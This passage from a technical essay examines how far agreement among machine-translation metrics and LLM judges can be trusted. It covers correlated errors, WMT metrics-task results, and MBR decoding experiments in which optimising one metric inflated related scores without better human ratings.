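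Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings for sources with normally distributed errors and found them "remarkably low".

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to LLM judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

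In Kohli's test, choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for e-commerce data, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but its 21 judges were still worth about 2.6 independent votes. In both studies, the panel provided far fewer independent votes than it had judges, though neither study concerns translation, so the exact values may not carry over.

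Here r is the correlation between the two metrics' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, a 2017 review of the field, advised researchers to use several evaluation methods and report the correlation between them. That correlation is between scores, which also move together because both metrics track quality. If v is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the errors, the correlation between two metrics' scores is (v + r)/(v + 1).

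Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual passages. Two metrics with independent errors would produce this correlation if the variance in quality were three times the variance in errors. If the two variances were equal, the correlation between the metrics' errors, r, would be 0.5, and if quality didn't vary at all, r would be 0.75. Three metrics with these error correlations would be equivalent to 3, 1.5 and 1.2 independent metrics respectively, so the correlation between scores isn't enough to determine how much evidence a set of metrics provides.

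Estimating r means comparing each metric with human ratings and correlating the differences. Mistakes in the ratings inflate the result, because a wrong rating makes two correct metrics appear to share an error. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models judged whether an article supported its summary. None matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on roughly 60% of the summaries, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. They probably shared many errors. However, the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels.

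### Choosing a rule for mixed results

A team that sees some scores rise and others fall needs a rule for whether to accept the change. The table uses the same invented metrics as before, which rise for 80% of real gains and 20% of false ones. In the right-hand column, the team has optimised one of the three, so that metric always rises.

| Rule | Independent errors: real gains accepted / false gains accepted | One metric optimised: real gains accepted / false gains accepted |
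|---|---|---|
| All three must rise | 51% / 1% | 64% / 4% |
| At least two must rise | 90% / 10% | 96% / 36% |
| Any one may rise | 99% / 49% | 100% / 100% |

If the metrics' errors are independent, requiring all three to rise rejects almost all false gains but also 49% of real ones. Accepting a rise in any one metric accepts almost all real gains but also 49% of false ones. Requiring at least two of the three to rise accepts more real gains and fewer false ones than a single metric does. If the metrics share all their errors, every rule accepts 80% of real gains and 20% of false ones.

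The right-hand column shows why a team should remove an optimised metric before counting votes. Under the strictest rule, the optimised metric is harmless because it never blocks a change. In a majority vote, it supplies one of the two rises a change needs, so false passes increase from 10% to 36%, compared with 20% for a single held-out metric.

The best rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. A team screening early variants can tolerate false passes because later tests will catch some of them, whereas an improvement it rejects may never be reconsidered. A published claim of progress calls for a stricter rule. Since that rule discards about half of all real gains even in this favourable case, failing it is only weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

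### What optimisation does to the errors

The error model also shows why a related metric is a poor check on an optimised one. If a team generates many translations of a passage and keeps the one that scores highest on metric 1, it tends to pick a translation for which Q, F and U₁ are all high, because the score is their sum. If the three vary equally and follow normal distributions, each contributes an average of 1 point to a score that is 3 points above average.

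A second metric from the same family shares Q and F, so it will show a gain of 2 points. A metric from another family shares only Q, so it will show the true gain of 1 point. In this example, the related metric is closer to the true gain than the optimised one, but still shows double the true gain. The odds in the table above are too generous when the remaining metrics belong to the same family, because they were calculated as if the optimisation didn't affect those metrics.

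Selection also breaks the model's assumption that a metric's errors are unrelated to quality. Among translations that all score 3 points above average on metric 1, those of lower quality must have larger positive errors in their scores. Correlations measured on ordinary translations may not hold for a set selected this way.

Stronger optimisation can produce outputs unlike any in the original data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied this outside translation in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the simulator's self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time became longer than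 before training. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences.

A correlation that stays high during training doesn't guarantee that the true goal improves, either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 study of similar simulations, measured correlations between proxy and true goal early and late in training. They were lower at the end but mostly still high, and only one of four environments had a negative correlation. Training still raised some proxies at the expense of the true goal. A correlation describes how two measures vary around their averages, so it can stay high while one average rises and the other falls.

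For translation, this means that an error correlation measured on ordinary systems may not apply to a system tuned with a metric. Pombal and colleagues point out that evaluating with a second metric assumes that the two metrics are related only through quality. They doubt that this holds for most neural metrics, and their experiments with COMET and BLEURT support that doubt.

Optimisation can also make an unrelated metric less informative. Selecting outputs with a neural metric often lowers BLEU, as it did in the opening example. If BLEU falls equally often for good and bad choices, the fall has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way, even though BLEU's errors have little to do with the neural metric's.

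### Independence against accuracy

A team that looks only for independence could end up with a useless metric. A random number generator has errors unrelated to those of COMET, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its agreement provides no evidence. How much a new metric adds to those already in use depends on both its accuracy and its independence.

Suppose a team has a metric that rises for 80% of real gains and 20% of false ones, and must choose a second. One candidate is just as accurate, but its errors have correlation r with the first metric's. Both metrics then rise for a fraction 0.64 + 0.16r of real gains and 0.04 + 0.16r of false ones. The other candidate's errors are independent of the first metric's, but it is much less accurate, rising for 60% of real gains and 40% of false ones.

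| Second metric | Likelihood ratio when both rise |
|---|---|
| Accurate, r = 0 | 16 |
| Accurate, r = 0.25 | 8.5 |
| Accurate, r = 0.5 | 6 |
| Accurate, r = 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Weak, independent | 6 |

The two candidates are equally useful at r = 0.5. The accurate metric is the better choice below that value, despite its shared errors, and the weak metric is more useful above it.

In practice, more accurate metrics tend to be less independent. They make few errors on easy cases, so their remaining errors often fall on the same hard ones. Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, which reduced the panel from nine judges to seven. This should have made the panel more varied, but its effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, which implies that the mean error correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44. Neural translation metrics have the same problem because their developers improve them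 with the same limited supply of human ratings.

Adding weaker judges doesn't reliably help. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's best judge was right 84.2% of the time, while the majority vote of all nine was right 77.7% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge. A simple vote gives weak and strong judges equal influence, so adding a weak judge can lower accuracy even when it contributes new information.

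Likelihood ratios avoid this by weighting each metric by its accuracy. BLEU is the obvious candidate for the weak but independent metric beside a neural one, because it shares little of the neural metric's design and matched human rankings less often than COMET did in Microsoft's comparisons of unrelated systems. With the invented rates above, a failure to rise on the weak metric multiplies the odds of a real gain by 40/60, or about 0.67, while a failure on an equally independent but accurate metric multiplies them by 0.25. If the neural metric rises and the other doesn't, the odds that the gain is real are still 2.7 to 1 when the other metric is weak, but only 1 to 1 when it is accurate.

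## What comparisons with human ratings show

To test a metric, researchers have people rate many systems' translations of the same texts, then check whether the metric orders the systems as the raters did. WMT has run an annual competition of this kind, the metrics task, since 2007. Such tests measure each metric's accuracy separately. The value of checking several metrics also depends on how often they are wrong together, which their separate accuracies don't reveal.

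### Pairwise and soft pairwise accuracy

A researcher with a new method usually wants to know which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore proposed judging metrics by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order:

accuracy = (pairs where Δmetric and Δhuman have the same sign) / (all pairs)

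Δ is the first system's score minus the second's. Guessing gives 50%.

This measure ignores how clear each difference is. A metric loses as much for reversing two nearly equal systems as for reversing a good one and a bad one. Since 2024 the WMT metrics task has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares degrees of certainty. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

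SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

Here p_h is the p-value from a test of whether the first system is better according to the human ratings, and p_m is the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. The test randomly swaps the two systems' scores many times and counts how often the first system's lead is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means a clear win for the first system, a value near 1 means a clear loss, and 0.5 means a tie.

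Suppose the raters clearly prefer the first system, with p_h = 0.02. A metric with p_m = 0.04 scores 0.98 for this pair, while one that barely favors the same system, with p_m = 0.45, scores 0.57. Pairwise accuracy would give both metrics full credit. If the raters' value is 0.48 and the metric's is 0.52, the two rankings differ, but the metric still scores 0.96 because both values indicate a near tie.

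### Why researchers moved away from correlation

From 2014, the WMT metrics task ranked metrics by Pearson's correlation between their system scores and the human ones. One or two very bad systems can dominate this number. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated the 2019 results without outliers, which they defined as systems whose human score was unusually far from the median. English–German had 22 systems, two of them outliers:

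| Metric | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-1 is the reference-based version of the QE metric YiSi-2. YiSi-2 correctly gave one terrible system a low score, but its scores were otherwise unrelated to the human ratings. BLEU's correlation with those ratings was almost as high as YiSi-1's until the outliers were removed. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

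Mathur and colleagues then compared pairs of systems. In more than half of the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU gain of up to 3 points, the human ratings did not differ significantly. Many published gains are only 1 or 2 points.

Kocmi and colleagues had far more data for their 2021 study: 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 systems, which Microsoft had collected while developing its translation service. Bilingual raters gave Direct Assessment scores based on the source, without seeing a reference. The table shows pairwise accuracy on all system pairs, on pairs where the human difference was statistically significant, and on the significant pairs tested on parliamentary debates.

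| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs | 78 significant pairs, debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 61.5% |

Much of the apparent error in the first column comes from pairs that human raters could hardly tell apart. The two surface metrics, BLEU and chrF, did little better than guessing on the debates, though the sample is small. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that these metrics cannot match halting speech to a fluent reference. If so, BLEU and chrF would often fail on the same debates for the same reason.

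### Did BLEU favour the systems it helped to choose?

In the Microsoft comparison described earlier, which also comes from the 2021 study, BLEU agreed with the raters more often on successive versions of a system than on unrelated systems. Among twelve metrics, BLEU ranked first on the successive versions, which the developers had selected with BLEU, and tenth on the unrelated pairs. BLEURT was steadier, agreeing with the raters on 96.9% of the successive versions and 93.5% of the unrelated pairs. The study calls these results indirect evidence that BLEU had misled the developers.

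The other explanation is that surface metrics work better when two systems are alike. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) found the same split in a larger Microsoft collection. A gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with the raters about 90% of the time for successive versions of the same system and about 55% of the time for unrelated systems. But this collection extends the earlier one, so BLEU had probably shaped many of its successive versions too.

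A test on another company's system suggests that similarity is not enough. For *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) collected Google Translate's output for the same texts over six years, in 12 translation directions. They had no human ratings and assumed that the newer of two versions was better. For versions less than a year apart, COMET-22 scored the newer one higher 73.9% of the time, chrF 71.4% and BLEU 68.2%. For translation from English, the figure was only about 57% for BLEU and chrF, compared with 71.6% for COMET-22, but for translation into English BLEU and chrF both did better than COMET-22. The assumption that newer versions are better is plausible but unchecked, and any metrics that Google used to choose its releases would have an advantage.

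### How large a difference people notice

In their 2024 study, Kocmi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how large a score difference must be before people are likely to agree with it. They took 6,530 pairs of systems and, for each size of gap, calculated the pairwise accuracy on the 300 pairs with gaps closest to that size. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the gap, in points, at which each metric reaches a given rate of agreement with the raters.

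| Agreement with raters | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 | 1.73 | 0.94 |
| 95% | never reached | never reached | 2.44 | 1.53 |

If a paper reports gains of 1 point on BLEU, chrF and BLEURT-20, the three results don't carry equal weight. By itself, a 1-point BLEU gain would agree with human raters a little under 65% of the time, and a 1-point BLEURT-20 gain nearly 80%. These rates can't simply be multiplied, because the study calibrated each metric separately.

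The thresholds are averages over many languages and kinds of system, and Kocmi and colleagues warn against treating them as exact. On WMT data, they were too strict for COMET-22 and much too lenient for an older QE version of COMET. The version of BLEURT also matters. BLEURT-20 ordered 78.6% of all pairs correctly, while the small model that the BLEURT software loads by default ordered 69.9% correctly, slightly less than BLEU.

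Every metric did worse on pairs from 2022 and 2023 than on older ones. BLEURT-20 fell from 82.1% to 69.8%, chrF from 76.0% to 61.4% and BLEU from 73.9% to 61.3%. The drop doesn't prove that the metrics have become less reliable, because the newer systems may have been closer in quality, the texts covered more subjects and the rating method had changed.

A significance test on a metric's scores does not test whether human ratings differ. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BLEU gap of 0.87 was enough for 80% confidence that the BLEU scores differed significantly, but a gap of 3.0 was needed for the same confidence that the human ratings did. For chrF, the gaps were 0.66 and 2.8.

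### BLEU, chrF and BLEURT in the WMT metrics tasks

The yearly results are not on one scale because WMT has changed its measures, but each row below compares metrics on the same data.

| Year | Measure | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | Best metric compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Correlation, outliers removed | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| 2023 | Pairwise accuracy | 81.5% | 79.5% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
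| 2024 | Average of system and segment level | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.686 | 0.725 |
| 2025 | Average of system and segment level | 0.657 | 0.672 | not tested | 0.698 |

The 2020 figures come from the 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues, who combined the published correlations across languages. They found no year from 2013 to 2020 in which BLEU correlated better with the ratings than chrF. The 2023 row comes from their 2024 study and covers ten common metrics. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2024 results, in which BLEURT was much closer to the leader than to BLEU.

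That pattern broke down in 2025. BLEU and chrF both finished ahead of COMET-22, which averaged 0.624, and ahead of MetricX-25, at 0.621. At system level, where the measure was SPA, the order was:

| Metric | SPA, 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 |
| chrF | 0.789 |
| BLEU | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 |
| Sentinel-src, which reads only the source | 0.509 |

Sentinel-src is not given the translation, so the last row shows what a useless metric scores. GPT-4.1 had the highest score at system level but scored lower than BLEU on single passages (0.489 against 0.543).

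Lavie and colleagues call the strong performance of surface metrics surprising and don't fully explain it. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same results, so the choice of SPA was not the cause. The 2025 test used deliberately difficult texts, passages as long as a paragraph and 16 language pairs instead of three. Trained metrics had little of this kind of material in their training data. One year of strong results on such texts doesn't cancel the earlier findings, but it weakens the case for always trusting a neural metric when it disagrees with BLEU and chrF.

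In the 2025 results, BLEU, chrF and some neural metrics also agreed less with human ratings where the references were poor. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose references raters had judged excellent with pairs whose references raters had ranked low. With the poor references, average SPA was 0.151 lower for BLEU and 0.152 lower for chrF. It fell by similar amounts for the neural metrics YiSi-1 (0.163) and BERTScore (0.148), but by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source. The two groups contained different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole gap. Still, reporting BLEU, chrF and BERTScore together does not protect a paper against a bad reference, even though BERTScore is neural. BLEURT also compares the output only with the reference, so it may have the same weakness.

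*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an LLM judge that looks for different types of error in separate passes. WMT had not yet released the human ratings, so the paper could report only the judge's own rankings. The judge ranked human-corrected machine translations first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, but translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Either the corrected versions were better or the judge prefers text that stays close to the source, and only human ratings can show which.

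### How much agreement between metrics adds

Mathur and colleagues measured how much the errors of five metrics overlap: BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1, TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference) and ESIM (a neural metric trained on human ratings). They counted a metric as wrong when its scores differed significantly between two systems but the raters' scores did not, or the reverse. Across 1,362 comparisons, BLEU and TER had an 80% overlap in their errors, and over half of each metric's errors were common to all five. ESIM's results differed somewhat more from the rest.

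An overlap of this size removes most of the benefit of agreement. If each of the five metrics is wrong on 30% of comparisons and their errors are independent, they are wrong only 1.4% of the time when they all agree. If all five share half of their errors, and err in the same direction, that figure rises to at least 18%.

Some of this overlap may come from having too few human ratings, which can keep a real difference from reaching significance. The study also predates the widespread use of BLEURT and COMET. Its clearest practical result is that when BLEU or TER conflicted with chrF, YiSi-1 or ESIM, BLEU or TER was more likely to be wrong.

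The 2021 accuracies set limits on how reliable agreement between BLEU and BLEURT can be. BLEU was wrong on 11.8% of the 1,717 significant pairs, and BLEURT on 6.2%. The table shows how the reliability of agreement changes with the overlap between their errors.

| Share of BLEURT's errors that BLEU also makes | How often the two agree | Both right when they agree | BLEURT right when they disagree |
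|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (independent errors) | 83.5% | 99.1% | 67% |
| 50% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 74% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 100% |

BLEURT alone was right on 93.8% of these pairs. The published accuracies fit every row, so agreement from BLEU could remove most of the remaining doubt or none of it. A researcher can tell which row applies by counting how often the two metrics agree, the figure in the second column. Kocmi and colleagues released their ratings and metric scores, so anyone can make this count for the systems in their collection.

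When people have ranked the same pairs of translations as the metrics, we can count how often the metrics agree with each other but disagree with people. This count separates errors the metrics share from real differences in quality. A correlation between the metrics' scores can't do this because it doesn't include human judgments.

### The human benchmark favours adequacy

A metric that agreed perfectly with the human ratings could still be more sensitive to some kinds of improvement than others. Translation researchers distinguish adequacy, how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from fluency, how natural and grammatical it is. Shayegh and colleagues split the MQM errors from five WMT test sets in 2023 and 2024 into these two classes and ranked the systems by each. The two rankings differed on 26% to 33% of system pairs.

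On those disputed pairs, the full MQM score sided with adequacy 86% of the time. WMT uses that score to judge metrics, so it rewards metrics that concentrate on meaning. Most metrics already do:

| Metric | Sides with adequacy on disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% |
| BLEU | 71% |
| chrF | 71% |
| COMET-22 | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |

Part of the tilt toward adequacy comes from MQM, which tends to penalize errors of meaning more heavily. The rest comes from the choice of systems in the WMT data, which differ more in adequacy than in fluency, so adequacy scores affect the overall ranking most.

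To reduce this second effect, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the real systems' translations. They sorted the translations of each passage by adequacy, then assigned the most adequate one to the first artificial system, the next most adequate to the second, and so on. They built another set the same way, sorting by fluency, and combined the two sets.

Changing the systems was enough to reorder the metrics. CometKiwi XXL fell from first place to seventh in pairwise accuracy, and a version of MetricX that Shayegh and colleagues had trained themselves rose from seventh to third. The artificial systems are unlike any that people use, and results for single test sets were noisy. But the reordering shows that a metric's place in the WMT ranking depends partly on which systems were included.

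This matters most for methods that trade adequacy against fluency. If a method makes translations more natural but loses a little meaning, BLEU, chrF and COMET scores may all fall even though some readers would prefer the new translations. The metrics would then agree because all three reward adequacy more than fluency. Shayegh and colleagues did not test BLEURT.

### Results for systems tuned to a metric

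Most of the systems in these studies were not tuned to the metric under test. Microsoft's developers tracked BLEU scores, but few of the systems were trained to raise COMET or BLEURT scores. A metric's high accuracy on ordinary systems is therefore weak evidence that it would accurately judge a system built to score well on it.

In the 2025 metrics task, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

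| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| Sentinel-cand, which reads only the output | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |

COMET-22 performed as well as BLEU once the suspect systems were removed, as one would expect if their developers had optimised them for COMET or a similar metric. These systems explain part of the surprising 2025 ranking, but even without them COMET-22 did not regain the lead over BLEU that it had in earlier years.

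The largest gain in the table, Sentinel-cand's, is harder to interpret. Sentinel-cand uses neither the source nor the reference, and developers have little reason to tune a system to it. It was trained on WMT ratings, as COMET was, so tuning to COMET may have raised Sentinel-cand scores as well. The remaining systems may also have been easier to rank. Lavie and colleagues had to infer which systems were tuned, and removing those systems changed the mix in other ways too.

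The thresholds from the 2024 study also can't predict which of the English–Chinese translations in the opening example people would prefer. A COMET gain of that size would normally mean that more than 90% of ratings favour the outputs chosen with COMET. But chrF fell by 3.48 points, and with a gap that large, raters normally prefer the system with the higher chrF score more than 90% of the time. Each figure may be right for ordinary pairs of systems with that gap on that metric, but neither was calculated for pairs whose COMET and chrF scores differ so much in opposite directions.

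## Experiments that choose translations with one metric

A metric's influence is easiest to measure when the translation model stays the same. Researchers can have one model generate many translations of a passage and use a metric to pick one, so that any difference from the model's ordinary output comes from the method of choosing. Most experiments of this kind use MBR decoding. In two of the largest, professional translators rated the results. One group preferred the translations chosen with a metric, and the other saw no improvement.

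### How MBR decoding works

MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a term from decision theory for choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. In translation, this means choosing the candidate with the highest expected score. Suppose human translators would render a source x in many ways, each version r with probability P(r | x). The ideal choice is the candidate h that scores best on average against all of these versions:

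best h = arg max Σᵣ u(h, r) × P(r | x)

Here u is the utility metric, the metric that MBR decoding maximises, and "arg max" means the h that gives the largest sum. Nobody knows P, so MBR decoding uses translations sampled from the model in place of human ones. Freitag and colleagues, who tested the method in the study that contains the "mit Ansage" example, give the practical rule:

chosen h = arg max (1/N) × Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ)

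The sampled translations y₁ to yₙ act as pseudo-references, and usually the same N samples are also the candidates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample N translations of the passage from the model.
2. Score each one with the utility metric against every sample, as if that sample were a human reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores.
4. Output the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a model produces three translations of the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung", which means that the train is running late. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

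| Candidate | Against "is late" | Against "is delayed" | Against "has left" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The train is delayed. | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| The train has left. | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The first candidate wins, and the mistranslation loses because it scores poorly against the other samples. But if the model had produced "The train has left." twice among four samples, it would win by 0.735 to 0.725, since each copy raises the other's score. A quirk in the metric can also change the result. If the metric added 0.04 whenever it compared "The train is delayed." with a different wording, that candidate would win with 0.81. The change is harmless here, but if the same metric were used for evaluation, the quirk would appear as a gain in quality.

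MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because N samples need N² scores, or a million for each sentence when N is 1,000. Reranking with a QE metric takes less because it scores each candidate only once, against the source.

### Better translations with lower BLEU scores

Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics as utility metrics. They trained a translation model with 375 million parameters, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2021 news test, and compared MBR decoding with beam search. The results for English–German, with MQM ratings by professional translators, were:

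| Output | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| Chosen with chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| Chosen with YiSi | 34.2 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| Chosen with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| Chosen with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

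Only the two outputs chosen with BLEURT differed significantly from beam search in the human ratings, and both were better. Yet the output chosen with BLEURT v0.2 scored 8.9 BLEU points and 4.8 chrF points lower than beam search, so both surface metrics wrongly indicated a loss of quality. Beam search's chrF lead was larger than the roughly 3 points that corresponded to 90% agreement with human raters in Microsoft's calibration on ordinary pairs of systems.

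BLEU and chrF give higher scores to the most common wording because it is the most likely to match a reference. The outputs chosen with BLEU were therefore close to those of beam search, with a BLEU score of 77.0 between the two. For the outputs chosen with BLEURT v0.2, that score was only 39.8. The second human translation of the test set also had lower BLEU and chrF scores than beam search, but its MQM error was only 0.388.

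The raters' error counts show that the gain went beyond style. With BLEURT v0.2 as the utility metric, major errors from terms that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward phrasing from 66 to 46, and omissions from 18 to 7. For German–English, the average MQM error fell from 0.345 to 0.272 while BLEU dropped from 33.1 to 28.4. The MQM improvement was not significant because beam search was already so good.

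The pseudo-references also worked as substitutes for human references, at least as measured by BLEURT. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT to score all 1,000 candidates for each sentence against a real human reference. The candidate chosen by MBR decoding had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam-search output.

#### When the same method made translations worse

Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a weaker model of 93 million parameters. For this comparison, professional translators rated each sentence from 0 (worst) to 6 (best).

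| Model | Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| 375 million parameters | Chosen with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | Beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| 93 million parameters | Chosen with BLEURT | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

BLEU fell by 8.9 points when people saw an improvement and by 10.4 when they saw a clear decline, so a researcher could not have distinguished the two cases by knowing only that BLEU had dropped sharply. BLEURT rose in both cases, as expected, since the translations were chosen using it, but it rose by only 0.8 points with the weaker model, compared with 7.4 with the stronger one.

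The weak model could have caused the problem by supplying poor candidates or poor pseudo-references. To separate these two effects, Freitag and colleagues took candidates from one model and pseudo-references from the other. Candidates from the larger model with pseudo-references from the smaller one scored 76.2 on BLEURT, while the reverse scored 73.0. Good candidates therefore seem to matter more than good pseudo-references, although nobody rated these mixed outputs.

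Reranking with a QE metric did worse still. When COMET-QE-21, a QE version of COMET, chose among the larger model's candidates, the human rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44. The score from the previous year's version, COMET-QE-20, rose from 36.0 to 43.5, so a closely related metric wrongly showed an improvement. BLEU, chrF and BLEURT all fell, this time in agreement with the human rating. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Such a candidate gets low scores in MBR decoding, which compares it with the other samples, but QE reranking doesn't make that comparison.

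### Higher neural scores without better translations

Until 2024, many researchers assumed that they could evaluate MBR output safely with any neural metric other than the utility metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this assumption. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, to generate 128 translations of each passage in 14 language pairs. Professional raters then applied MQM to 400 passages in each of six pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English.

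In the table below, the metric scores are averages over all 14 pairs and the MQM errors are averages over the six. BLEU is the average of sentence scores.

| Output | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU | MQM error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 | 1.52 |
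| Chosen with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 | 1.59 |
| Chosen with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 17.6 | 1.77 |

Choosing translations with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, and XCOMET and CometKiwi scores also improved. The raters' MQM error score did not improve; it rose slightly, but not significantly. A paper that chose translations with MetricX and evaluated them only with XCOMET and CometKiwi would have reported an improvement that the raters did not find.

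The results for MetricX-QE, the version that scores translations against the source alone, are more worrying. People rated the translations chosen with it significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, yet six other metrics (MetricX, two sizes of XCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi) all scored them higher.

Two other neural metrics, BLEURT and COMET-22, correctly showed a slight drop for both kinds of selection, even though they were also trained on WMT ratings. BLEU and chrF fell too, so a researcher using the usual set of BLEU, chrF and BLEURT would have rejected both methods. The drop in BLEURT was better evidence against the methods than the drops in BLEU and chrF, because both of those metrics had also fallen in the 2022 experiment, where the translations improved.

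#### What went wrong in the chosen translations

Choosing translations with MetricX lowered the MQM error score for style, terminology and local convention from 0.43 to 0.30, but raised the score for accuracy errors from 0.80 to 0.98. The score for fluency errors barely changed.

One example comes from a Chinese customer's account of a late order. Asked whether the goods had shipped, the seller replied "not yet" and promised to send them that afternoon. Using either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL as the utility metric led to a version in which the seller did not "have it in stock yet". The rater gave this version 10 points for accuracy errors and the greedy translation none. MetricX rated the wrong version better even when given the human reference, while CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 both scored that version below the greedy translation.

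Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suffer because the version of MetricX they used for MBR decoding compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, they raise one another's scores, as the two copies of "The train has left." did above. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does take the source as input and its choices had even more accuracy errors, at 1.06.

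#### Choosing with several metrics at once

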